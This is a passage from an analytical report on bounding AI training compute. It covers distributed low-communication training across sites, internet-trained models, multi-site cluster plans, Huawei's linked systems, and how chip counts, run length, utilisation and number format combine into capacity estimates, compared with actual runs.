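With 500 batches per round, the sites send 500 times less data, and in the DiLoCo experiments quality fell only slightly. Quality falls because the copies drift apart during a round, so their average differs slightly from what joint training would have produced. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this loss on a small language model trained across two nodes. Perplexity, an error measure for which lower is better, was 34.1 with an exchange after every batch, 35.4 with one every 128 batches and 36.4 with one every 512. With four nodes, however, the model that exchanged every 128 batches beat the conventional one, so these differences are partly noise.

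Later methods send even less. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into pieces and sends them one after another while training continues, so the chips don't have to stop for the exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo for a model with 72 billion parameters. SparseLoCo sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 differences, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That takes 896 bits, 146 times less than the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 as 32-bit numbers. Each site adds whatever it left out to its next contribution. Since the sites exchange only every 30 batches, the total falls by a factor of about 4,400.

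With SparseLoCo, each site training a trillion-parameter model would send 2.2e11 bits per round, which takes under four minutes at 1 Gbit/s. Each site would also have to download every other site's contribution. The method might work less well for a model this size, which is 14 times larger than any that Lidin and colleagues trained with it.

### What the savings cost

Slow links leave chips idle. In the INTELLECT-1 run, which the company Prime Intellect coordinated over the internet, the nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7, so the chips were idle 16% of the time. This lowers utilisation and therefore the number of operations in the run.

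Splitting a run across sites also makes the model improve less per operation. Epoch AI estimates that splitting a DiLoCo run among eight nodes instead of one is equivalent to using 1.5 times less computation, and extrapolates to a factor of 6 for 10,000 nodes. By the same rule, a run at 23 sites would lose a factor of about 1.8. This loss doesn't lower a capacity bound, because the chips still do all the arithmetic, but a model trained with 1e27 FLOP at 23 sites would be only about as good as one trained with 5.4e26 FLOP at a single site.

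Newer work from Google suggests a smaller loss. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, once conventionally and once with eight groups of chips that rarely exchanged updates. The average scores on text benchmarks were 70.1 and 69.8, respectively. A smaller model trained with about a twentieth of the computation scored 60.1. If scores rise steadily with each doubling of computation, losing a factor of 1.5 should lower the score by about 1.4 points, and the actual gap of 0.3 corresponds to a factor of only 1.1. But conventional runs with equal computation differed by up to half a point, so the true loss could be zero or somewhat larger than this estimate. The largest model in these comparisons had 9 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of leading developers.

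Splitting a run can also raise utilisation, since a conventional run stops or slows down whenever a chip fails. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year. Conventional training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could quickly drop the failed chips and continue, while training in eight separate groups reached 88%. The assumed failure rate is much higher than Meta's, which was one GPU failure per chip every nine years. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 133,000 in the simulation. With 150,000 simulated chips, conventional training reached 88% and eight groups reached 98%. Meta's count leaves out faults in other equipment, so the real advantage of splitting probably lies between these two cases.

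### The largest models trained over the internet

Several small companies have used these methods to train language models on chips at many locations connected only by ordinary internet. The FLOP figures below use the rule of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions with four answers each, so guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU score |
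|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (conventional training) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4e23 | 65.6% |

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called the company's own Consilience model the largest distributed pre-training run ever. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU and scored below the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on every benchmark that Lidin and colleagues compared, so the size of such a run is a poor guide to the model's quality. Covenant-72B, which had taken the record by March 2026, is much better and roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join the Covenant-72B run, and a validator checked how much each contribution reduced the model's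 errors before including it.

Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025. The largest training runs over the internet have been growing about 20-fold a year, and the largest conventional ones about fivefold. At those rates, the gap would close in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts it will, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43e18 FLOP/s at its peak, enough for a run of about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. A budget of about $30 billion, the amount Bitcoin miners have spent on equipment, would pay for a run of about 3e27 FLOP.

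Some parts of training need even less communication. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer then adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that scored best. Chips that only generate attempts need just an occasional copy of the latest parameters. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes this way, and the generating nodes supplied four times as much computation as those that updated the model. Where a rule counts the computation used to generate data towards the size of a run, as the European Commission's guidelines do for synthetic data, poorly connected chips can add a lot of FLOP.

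### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

A large company can lay its own fibre instead of relying on the public internet, and exchange gradients after every batch, even across thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI worked out what this would take for a run on 10 GW of power, more than any single American site could easily get. Its plan connects 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, in a ring of 4,800 km of fibre. The sites would hold 51,000 NVL72 racks, or about 9 million H100e, nearly half of the world's stock at the end of 2025. At 30% utilisation for 100 days, the racks would perform about 5e28 FLOP, a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

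The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI extrapolates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments, which means 1.8 million updates of about 4.8 seconds each. Each gradient exchange has to finish within about 250 milliseconds to add no more than 5% to the run's length. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients total 1.15e15 bits, which take 190 milliseconds to send over a link of 6 petabits per second. Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring, so the total is 214 milliseconds, just under the limit.

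Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, but Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost only $290 million and the switches $120 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centres. Getting permits to lay cables across several states would be harder than raising the money.

The plan is sensitive to the batch size. With DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens per batch, the same run would need 32 million updates of 0.27 seconds each. A 0.21-second exchange after each update would lengthen the run by up to 80%, unless the chips could do most of the exchange while they calculate. The company could also use methods like DiLoCo and accept the loss of quality.

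Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses if they can get enough power, because long links add points of failure and engineering work. It thinks they would spread a cluster over many sites only for runs above about 10 GW.

### The limit from latency

More bandwidth can shorten an exchange, but it can't make signals travel faster through optical fiber. Each update also has to wait for the one before it, so the number of updates in a given time is limited. The useful batch size is limited too, so the run can process only a limited number of tokens in that time.

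Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 includes an example of an 11,000 km loop through the major American data centres. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel the loop, and each exchange takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could therefore fit at most 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that is about 1.4e16 tokens. A developer who follows the usual rule of thumb of enlarging the model in proportion to the data would use about 6e31 FLOP. Because model and data grow together, cutting the run to 100 days divides the limit by nine, to about 7e30 FLOP.

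Delays inside the chips and racks also add up, because a model's layers have to run one after another. Epoch AI estimates that these delays cap a training run at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. Even the lower figure is 60 times the size of the run in the 10 GW plan, so power and chip supply will limit runs long before latency does.

### What developers have said about training across sites

Epoch AI reports that Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 in several data-centre buildings near one another, and guesses from the likely size of the run that there were two to four. Google also reportedly trained the earlier Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre, but it is unclear how far apart they were. In May 2025 Nvidia tested data parallelism between two data centres 1,000 km apart, on a model with 340 billion parameters. Microsoft has said that it wants a network "to enable large-scale distributed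 training across multiple, geographically diverse" regions of Azure, its cloud service.

Google has given the most detail about a run with slow links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing links between data centres can provide. Sending all the parameters at 16 bits each over such a connection takes 38 to 96 seconds. By Google's account, the run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional exchanges. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method required 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training.

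These runs show that the methods work, though the models trained across distant sites are much smaller than the leading models. Companies may have trained larger ones this way without announcing it.

### Mixed and weakly linked chips

Fleets usually contain several generations of chips. If a developer gives each chip the same share of every batch, the fastest chips wait for the slowest. This is easy to fix between sites, because a site with half the speed can process half as much text.

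Google's newer method can also mix chips without careful balancing. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of TPUs, where the slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest, and added 10% random variation in speed. When every group had to wait for the rest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When the system waited only briefly for slower groups, the chips stayed busy and the model was about as good. When it didn't wait at all, the model's quality dropped sharply.

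The same researchers also let extra groups join for part of a run, to imitate chips that are free only at night. They quadrupled the number of groups for half of the computation, and the run took 62% of the normal time, as expected if the extra chips were no less efficient for joining late. In principle, a fleet that serves users during the day could join a training run at night in this way.

Chips with slow connections to other chips are less useful for large training runs. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 900 gigabytes per second for an H100's NVLink connection, compared with 64 for PCIe 4.0, the standard connection inside ordinary computers. Many workstation graphics cards have only a PCIe connection, which makes them poorly suited to tensor parallelism, so their H100e overstates how much they add to training a large model.

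These cards can still help with training by generating data or by each holding a few layers in a pipeline. Pluralis Research, which works on training over the internet, trained a model with 8 billion parameters in such a pipeline, compressing the activations between layers up to 100-fold. Slow links also matter less in a pipeline as models grow, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data sent between chips but quadruples the arithmetic. A central estimate can reasonably leave these cards out of a large training run, but a strict upper bound should count them.

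### Huawei's linked systems

Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, so the company links more of them together. *Huawei's Interconnect Bet* (Liao) describes its CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips by optical cable across 16 racks. The system reaches about 300e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, against 180e15 for an NVL72. Each Huawei chip can send only 2,800 Gbit/s, 39% as much as a GPU in the NVL72. But a 910C does much less arithmetic, so the CloudMatrix has about a quarter more bandwidth for each operation. It draws 559 kW, compared with 145 kW for the NVL72, so it uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing.

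Huawei scheduled a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for the fourth quarter of 2026. It links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips with a total 8-bit speed of 8e18 FLOP/s, or about 4,000 H100e. At 30% utilisation for 100 days, it could complete a training run of 2e25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's. The Atlas 960, due a year later, should link 15,488 chips with a total of about 15,000 H100e. In June 2026, Colossus 2 had as much computing power as 275 Atlas 950s, so a Chinese developer would have to connect hundreds of them over a slower network to match it.

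These are only targets, and Liao calls Huawei's approach unproven for the largest training runs. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman wrote that all of Huawei's publicly disclosed training runs had used only several thousand Ascend chips. They also described software that often crashes and a chip supply split among dozens of developers. The Ascend chips that Huawei hoped to make in 2025 could in theory do 1e28 FLOP in a year, but no single Chinese company had most of them. That split limits what one company could do, but not what the Chinese state could do by pooling the chips.

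### How large real clusters are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 large AI systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. Among the leading systems, the one with the most chips in January 2019 was Summit, at a US government laboratory, with 27,648 GPUs. By March 2025 it was Colossus 1, with 200,000. The number of chips in the leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year, as did the speed of each chip, so total speed doubled every nine months. On that trend, the largest system would have had about 360,000 chips in June 2026. Colossus 2 had about 440,000 by then, so the growth has continued at least as fast.

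The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power. It includes only systems with at least 1% of the speed of the fastest one at the time, which was equivalent to about 2,000 H100s in March 2025. It is therefore useful for studying the largest clusters but unreliable for counting mid-sized ones.

Pilz and colleagues count all the chips on one campus as one system, although the chips may not share a fast network. Colossus 2, for instance, consists of two clusters and a later expansion. Its developers may have joined all three for one run or may use them for different purposes. A single run at the site could have used at most about 440,000 chips, but the largest run there may well have used only a quarter or half of them.

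### What to assume from outside

An outsider can learn little about a site's network directly. They can infer the links inside a rack from the type of chip, because an NVL72 always comes with NVLink. The network between buildings is much harder to assess because buried cables, unlike cooling units, can't be seen and counted from outside. Company statements and technical papers help, and long cables need permits, which may be public. Finding no sign of a connection is weak evidence that none exists, especially since a company with billions of dollars of chips can afford to build one.

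A central estimate can reasonably start from the actor's largest campus, or from a group of campuses it is known to have linked. A cautious upper bound should include all the actor's data-centre chips, whatever their type or location, and make no deduction for the network. For Anthropic at the end of 2025, this means counting all of its roughly 1.19 million H100e rather than the 470,000 at its Indiana campus, which raises the result 2.5-fold.

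The same applies to undeclared chips, which are missing from the inventory used to calculate a bound. Epoch AI notes that very small data centres offer little advantage for training, except perhaps that they are easier to conceal. Ten buildings with 10,000 H100s each, all too small for Epoch AI's site database, could together do a 5e26 FLOP run, about the size of Grok 4's, in 100 days at 30% utilisation. Nobody has publicly shown that methods like DiLoCo work at that scale, and the model would probably be somewhat worse than one trained at a single site. But known results give no firm reason to rule out such a run, so a law or treaty that defines a cluster by its location or link speed could miss all ten buildings.

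## How large a run does the hardware allow?

After counting an actor's chips and deciding how many can work together, an analyst still needs two inputs for the formula, the length of the run and the utilisation. Neither appears in sales records or satellite images, and for a company as well documented as OpenAI, both are less certain than the number of chips.

### How long runs last

Epoch AI has collected the lengths of notable training runs since 2010. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 15 days in 2020, but the collection's six runs above 1e25 FLOP, for models released from March 2023 to February 2025, each took 89 to 104 days. They include GPT-4 (95 days), Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (100), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (89) and xAI's Grok 3 (90). A central value of 100 days therefore fits the largest runs of known length well.

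Among leading language models, training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI analysis of 38 models. The six largest runs don't follow this trend. Grok 3's run was about 17 times the size of GPT-4's but five days shorter. The data end in July 2025, so developers may have done longer runs since.

Some runs have lasted much longer than three months. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B for 180 days, and OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a system that played a video game, for 296 days. Both runs were small by today's standards, but they suggest that there is no technical barrier to training for more than three months.

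The main reason to stop is economic. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer with a fixed sum of money and a deadline. If it buys chips early, they have more time to work. If it buys late, it gets better chips for the same money. The FLOP per dollar by the deadline T, for a run that starts at time S, is

H(S) × (T − S),

where H(S) is the computing speed that a dollar buys at time S. If H grows at a rate g per year, a short delay raises the first factor in proportion to g and lowers the second in proportion to 1/(T − S). Waiting pays as long as the first effect is larger, so the best length for the run is 1/g years.

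Chips are not the only thing that improves while a developer waits. Training methods get better, so each operation achieves more, and budgets grow. Sevilla and colleagues added up these growth rates:

| What improves during the wait | Growth rate g, per year | Best length, 1/g |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
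| Chips, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

Epoch AI has since updated the second row. It now estimates that methods improve threefold each year and that chips do 1.35 times as much per dollar each year. The growth rate is then ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, and the best run length is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

This is still nearly three times as long as the largest known runs. In a comment on *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an Epoch AI researcher defended the model as "a compelling upper bound" but accepted that developers also weigh other considerations. Sevilla and colleagues name several of these considerations. Nobody knows how fast chips and methods will improve, which makes a long commitment risky. Hardware also fails. While training its OPT model, Meta couldn't keep 128 servers running for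 more than a day or two without someone stepping in. A developer that rents chips can also wait until shortly before its deadline and rent many more for a short time.

These arguments concern how long a run is worthwhile, but longer runs are possible. A government that can't buy better chips next year has less reason to wait for them, and a developer that wants to hide a run may prefer to use few chips for a long time. For a strict bound, the one-year limit from the study for the European Commission is safer than Epoch AI's 8.6 months.

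### Utilisation in pre-training and reinforcement learning

Most published utilisation figures describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of computing for reinforcement learning, where utilisation is much lower. Chips spend most of that stage on inference, because the model writes out its attempts one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and they do little arithmetic with the parameters before they have to fetch more.

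Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used assumed utilisation rates to estimate what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had spent on their models. For pre-training they assumed 15–35%, which is lower than Epoch AI's usual range because they assumed the models ran on H800s, which have slower links than H100s. For reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix that describes their simulation. The lower ends differ by a factor of five, and outsiders have little evidence to choose between the two ranges.

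Suppose a developer uses its chips for pre-training half the time, at 30% utilisation, and for reinforcement learning the other half, at 5%. Average utilisation is then 17.5%, and the run is 42% smaller than one with pre-training alone. Reinforcement learning contributes only a seventh of the operations. A central estimate for a recent model should allow for this, but an upper bound should assume only pre-training, because the developer could choose to do that.

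### Number format

Denain and Wu's percentages are shares of the 16-bit peak for every model in their sample except MiniMax-M2, which its developer trained in 8-bit numbers. A share of 15–35% of the 16-bit peak is about 8–18% of the 8-bit peak, which H100e uses. Epoch AI chose 8-bit speeds because it believes the major AI laboratories now train in that format. The choice is probably right for OpenAI but doubtful for smaller developers, and a run at 30% of the 16-bit peak is half as large as the figures below suggest.

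It may also be wrong for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI counts a chip's 8-bit speed whether the chip works on integers or floating-point numbers, but training needs floating-point numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the Ascend 910C a 16-bit speed of up to 0.8e15 FLOP/s and reports that Huawei's next generation will support "modern data formats". If the 910C's fast 8-bit mode works only on integers, Horinger would have to train in 16-bit numbers.

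A limit based on 8-bit speed could be too low for newer chips. IFP points out that the speed advantage of Nvidia's Blackwells over its Hoppers is much larger on 4-bit numbers. If halving the bits doubles the speed, as it usually does, a developer that managed to train in 4-bit numbers could do twice as many operations on Blackwells as their 8-bit peak allows.

### What H100e leaves out

H100e measures only arithmetic speed, so an H200 counts the same as an H100. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads from it about 40% faster. These memory differences matter most for inference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which use a model for many steps in a row, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

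Slow memory lowers a chip's utilisation in training, but on paper the 910C doesn't have this problem. It reads 3.2 terabytes per second from memory, or 4 bytes for every thousand 16-bit operations it can do, compared with 3.4 bytes for an H100. Huawei does use more memory than Nvidia for each unit of computing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte in 2026 and will get nine times as much in 2028. This means Huawei can make fewer chips when memory is scarce, but it doesn't slow down the chips Huawei already has.

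The slower links and unreliable software that Blablová and Rahman describe lower utilisation, so 30% is probably generous for a run at Horinger. But software can improve without outsiders being able to tell, so an upper bound should still allow for 30%.

### A site, a company and a country

At 30% utilisation for 100 days, one H100e does

1.979e15 × 0.30 × 8.64e6 ≈ 5.1e21 FLOP.

Multiplying this by the chip counts gives the central estimates in the third column. The last column assumes 60% utilisation for a full year, which gives 7.3 times as much.

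| Hardware | H100e | 100 days at 30%, FLOP | One year at 60%, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 4.2e26 | 3.0e27 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1.11 million | 5.7e27 | 4.2e28 |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 8.9e27 | 6.5e28 |
| China, end of 2025 | 2.8 million | 1.4e28 | 1.0e29 |

The figures for the two sites agree with the total speeds that Epoch AI publishes, which are 1.60e20 operations per second at Horinger and 2.20e21 at Colossus 2.

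At Horinger's rate, Huawei could pass 1e26 FLOP in 24 days. With every rack full, the central estimate would rise to 5.5e26. If Huawei can train only in 16-bit numbers, the estimate would fall to 2.1e26.

The figure for Colossus 2 applies only to someone who can use the whole site. SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and Cursor, so in practice each has a lower limit. The figure for OpenAI includes the chips that were serving its users, and assumes that they could all switch to training for 100 days.

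China's figure depends on the largest assumption, that the whole national stock of chips could work on one run. Leaving out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad lowers the figure to 9.2e27, which is still 22 times what Horinger could do. To reach even that, the state would have to take chips from dozens of companies and connect sites across the country, some with Nvidia chips and some with Huawei's.

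### Which input matters most

The central estimates don't show how uncertain each input is. OpenAI's fleet is a good example because its chip count is better documented than most. We can use Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of chips.

For utilisation, we can assume 15% to 60% of the 8-bit peak. The low end is equivalent to 30% of the 16-bit peak, and the high end is the highest value in the study for the European Commission. For duration, we can assume 60 to 180 days. Recent large runs usually last at least 60 days, and Falcon-180B's lasted 180.

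| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low | Share of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, H100e | 1.25 million | 2.19 million | 1.75 | 9% |
| Utilisation | 15% | 60% | 4 | 56% |
| Duration | 60 days | 180 days | 3 | 35% |

Utilisation is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate, although half of its range on a logarithmic scale comes from the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Knowing the number format would narrow the estimate much more than knowing exactly how many chips OpenAI had, which would hardly narrow it.

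The chip count contributes more of the uncertainty where it is poorly known. ChinaTalk's range for China, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, spans a factor of 2.7. With the same ranges for utilisation and duration, the count accounts for about a quarter of the uncertainty, so better evidence on smuggling and renting would help more there.

### Multiplying the highest values or drawing at random

An analyst can combine the three ranges by multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones. For OpenAI this gives 1.9e27 to 4.0e28 FLOP, a 21-fold range. Either end is very unlikely if the errors are unrelated.

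The usual alternative is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times (Denain and Wu used 50,000 draws). The analyst then reports the interval that leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the results, as Epoch AI does for its chip counts.

For a simple product, one can get the same answer on paper. Suppose each input follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If R is the ratio of the high end of an interval to the low end, the ratios combine like this:

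(ln R)² = (ln 1.75)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 3)²

The result is R = 6.4, much less than 21, because high values of one input are often offset by low values of another. The 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet is 3.5e27 to 2.2e28 FLOP, with a median of about 9e27. The last column of the table above gives each input's share of the sum on the right-hand side.

The estimate's 95th percentile is 2.2e28, so there is a one in twenty chance that the true value is higher. There is about a 1 in 290 chance that it is above 4.0e28, the product of the three inputs' upper values, because each of those values is only the top of a 90% interval. For example, one input could be far above its interval while the other two are high.

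A strict bound has to rest on limits instead of intervals. OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 GW could be as much as 1.95 GW before rounding. If all of that power had gone to GB200s, OpenAI would have had 2.36 million H100e. At 60% utilisation for a year, these could do 8.8e28 FLOP, ten times the central estimate. This bound fails only if OpenAI misstated its power, ran its chips below full power to install more of them, or exceeded 60% utilisation.

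The interval also assumes that the errors are unrelated. A developer with excellent engineers may both reach high utilisation and keep a run going for longer. If the correlation between utilisation and duration were 0.5, the interval would widen to between 2.9e27 and 2.7e28. Denain and Wu faced this problem with several models from the same companies. In each round of the simulation, they drew one utilisation figure for all the models because they thought the true value depended mostly on the period, not the model.

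A more basic objection is that developers partly choose utilisation and duration. The ranges above come from ordinary runs, but an actor that wants the largest possible run will pick a long duration and put its best engineers on raising utilisation, so its chance of exceeding 2.2e28 is higher than one in twenty. The simulation can estimate what a typical developer would do with the fleet, but it can't give probabilities for a determined one.

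Errors also shrink when an analyst adds uncertain quantities instead of multiplying them. ChinaTalk's range for China doesn't account for this. If the errors in its four sources were unrelated, the distances from the central estimates to the high ends would combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The range would then be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e instead of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That would allow a run of 1.1e28 to 2.1e28 FLOP at 30% for 100 days. The method is only approximate for lopsided ranges like the one for smuggled chips.

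### Chips that arrive during the run

The calculations so far use a stock frozen on one date, but AI fleets grow quickly. OpenAI's went from 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If a stock grows at a steady percentage rate, its average over a run is

(stock at the end − stock at the start) ÷ ln(stock at the end ÷ stock at the start).

For OpenAI in 2025 this comes to about 900,000 H100e. A run that lasted the whole year and used every new chip would have reached 1.7e28 FLOP at 30% utilisation, 2.3 times what the chips OpenAI had in December 2024 could have done alone.

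Growth matters less for a 100-day run, but it makes the date of the count important. The 8.9e27 in the table is based on OpenAI's fleet staying at 1.74 million. For a run that ended on the last day of 2025, the average fleet was smaller, so the result is 7.3e27. For a run that started that day, the result is 1.1e28 if the fleet kept growing at the same rate.

Single sites grow in steps. Colossus 2 had 556,000 H100e on 6 April 2026 and 1.11 million on 15 June, according to Epoch AI's reconstruction. A 100-day run that began on 6 April could have used 556,000 H100e for 70 days and 1.11 million for 30, for a total of 3.7e27 FLOP. Using only the April count would have given 2.9e27 FLOP, and using only the June count 5.7e27. An upper bound for a run that starts today should therefore use the number of chips expected when the run ends.

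The developer has to be able to add chips to a run that is already going. Epoch AI believes this is possible with engineering effort, and Google's experiments with groups of chips that join late support that on a small scale. A developer that can put next quarter's budget into the current run has no reason to wait for it, so future budgets no longer affect how long a run should last. In the case Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, where chips and methods improve and new money can go into the current run, the best length is 10.2 months instead of 6.5.

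### How earlier forecasts fared

Several people have published estimates of this kind, and one is now old enough to check against what happened. *Largest AI model (in terms of compute) in 2 years*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated what a developer could train within two years if it immediately spent $10 billion on computing. A hardware engineer with no experience of AI hardware wrote it in about ten hours as a test for a job application.

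The engineer started from an estimate of 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4 and scaled it up:

- ten times as many chips, or 100,000 to 200,000 H100s;
- three times the speed per chip;
- a run two and a half to three times as long;
- half the utilisation, 20% instead of 40%, because nobody had used so many chips at once;
- a factor of 1.5 for training partly in 8-bit numbers.

These factors multiply to between 56 and 68, which the engineer rounded down to 50 to get 1e27 FLOP. The post's summary gives a 90% interval of 3e26 to 5e27 FLOP, but its last line puts the upper end at 4e27.

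The chips arrived more or less on schedule. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e by September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI trained there, took 3.5e26 FLOP, which is just inside the engineer's interval and about a third of the central figure of 1e27. Most of the gap comes from the run's duration. The engineer expected the developer to aim for about a year, with six months as the minimum, but Grok 3's run took 90 days. At the same pace, a six-month run would have reached 7e26 FLOP and a one-year run 1.4e27, so the central figure falls between them. The engineer thus estimated quite well what the hardware allowed but predicted poorly how the developer would use it. This is only one run, though, and its size is itself an estimate.

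The AI 2027 *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That implies about 18 million at the end of 2025 and 37 million at the end of October 2026. Epoch AI's sales data give 20 million for the first date and, if growth has continued, more than 40 million for the second, so the forecast has been slightly too low so far. It also predicted that the two or three largest developers would each hold 15–20% of the stock. Each would then have 15 to 20 million H100e at the end of 2027, enough for a run of 8e28 to 1e29 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation.

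When Epoch AI launched its site database in November 2025, it extrapolated the growth of training runs and concluded that the largest run in two years could use about 2.5 million H100e. At the usual settings, that would be 1.3e28 FLOP, about a sixth to an eighth of AI 2027's figures for the same period. The estimates are compatible because Epoch AI's is for the run a developer will probably do, while AI 2027's are based on the chips it will have.

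## How close have real runs come to the limit?

The used fraction is the size of an actual run divided by the developer's capacity bound at the time. It ranges from about 3% to 42% for runs that developers have documented or outsiders have estimated with some care. No known run has exceeded its developer's bound. xAI has come closest, while Meta and DeepSeek used only a few percent of their capacity, mainly because each gave its run a small share of its chips.

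### Seven runs and the fleets behind them

The training compute figures for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B in the table below come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models trained with at least 1e25 FLOP. Where a developer had published the number of parameters and the amount of training text, Epoch AI calculated the compute from those. Where it had published neither, Epoch AI often estimated the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it gave 2.6e25 FLOP instead of 3.8e25 for Llama 3.1 405B, and 4.6e24 instead of 1.0e24 for DeepSeek-V2. The other five figures in the table are separate estimates, based mostly on the developer's hardware or the amount of training text.

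The capacity column shows how much compute the developer's chip stock could deliver in 100 days at 30% of its 8-bit peak, or 5.1e21 FLOP per H100e. The used fractions would be 7.3 times smaller if measured against the strict bound.

| Run | Size, FLOP | Developer's stock, H100e | 100-day capacity, FLOP | Used fraction | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 103,000 | 5.3e26 | 4% | Stock counted nine months after the release |
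| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 248,000 | 1.3e27 | 3% | Stock counted five months after the release |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.0e26 | 212,000 | 1.1e27 | 18% | Size of the cluster, number format |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3e24 | 24,500 | 1.3e26 | 3% | Stock is an outside claim |
| Grok 3 | 3.5e26 | 203,000 | 1.0e27 | 34% | Size of the run |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 234,000 | 1.2e27 | 42% | Size of the run |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.0e25 | 16,800 | 8.6e25 | 12% | Stock is the run's own cluster only |

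The figure for GPT-4 is the least useful because OpenAI's earliest disclosed capacity is for the end of 2023, and the company had fewer chips when it trained the model. Outside estimates put the cluster for the run at up to 25,000 A100s, or about 7,900 H100e. If OpenAI had owned or rented no other chips, GPT-4 would have used about 52% of its capacity, so the true fraction lies between 4% and 52%.

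Anthropic isn't in the table because nobody has a good estimate for any of its large runs. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, is 1.5e26 FLOP. Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so the fraction would be about 14%.

### Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.5 step by step

Llama 3.1 405B is among the best documented large runs. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

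6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP.

The hardware gives the same answer. Meta used about 16,400 H100s for 89 days, which at full 16-bit speed would have produced 1.25e26 FLOP, so the run achieved about 30% of that peak. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI division had 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which could do

248,000 × 1.979e15 × 0.30 × 8.64e6 ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

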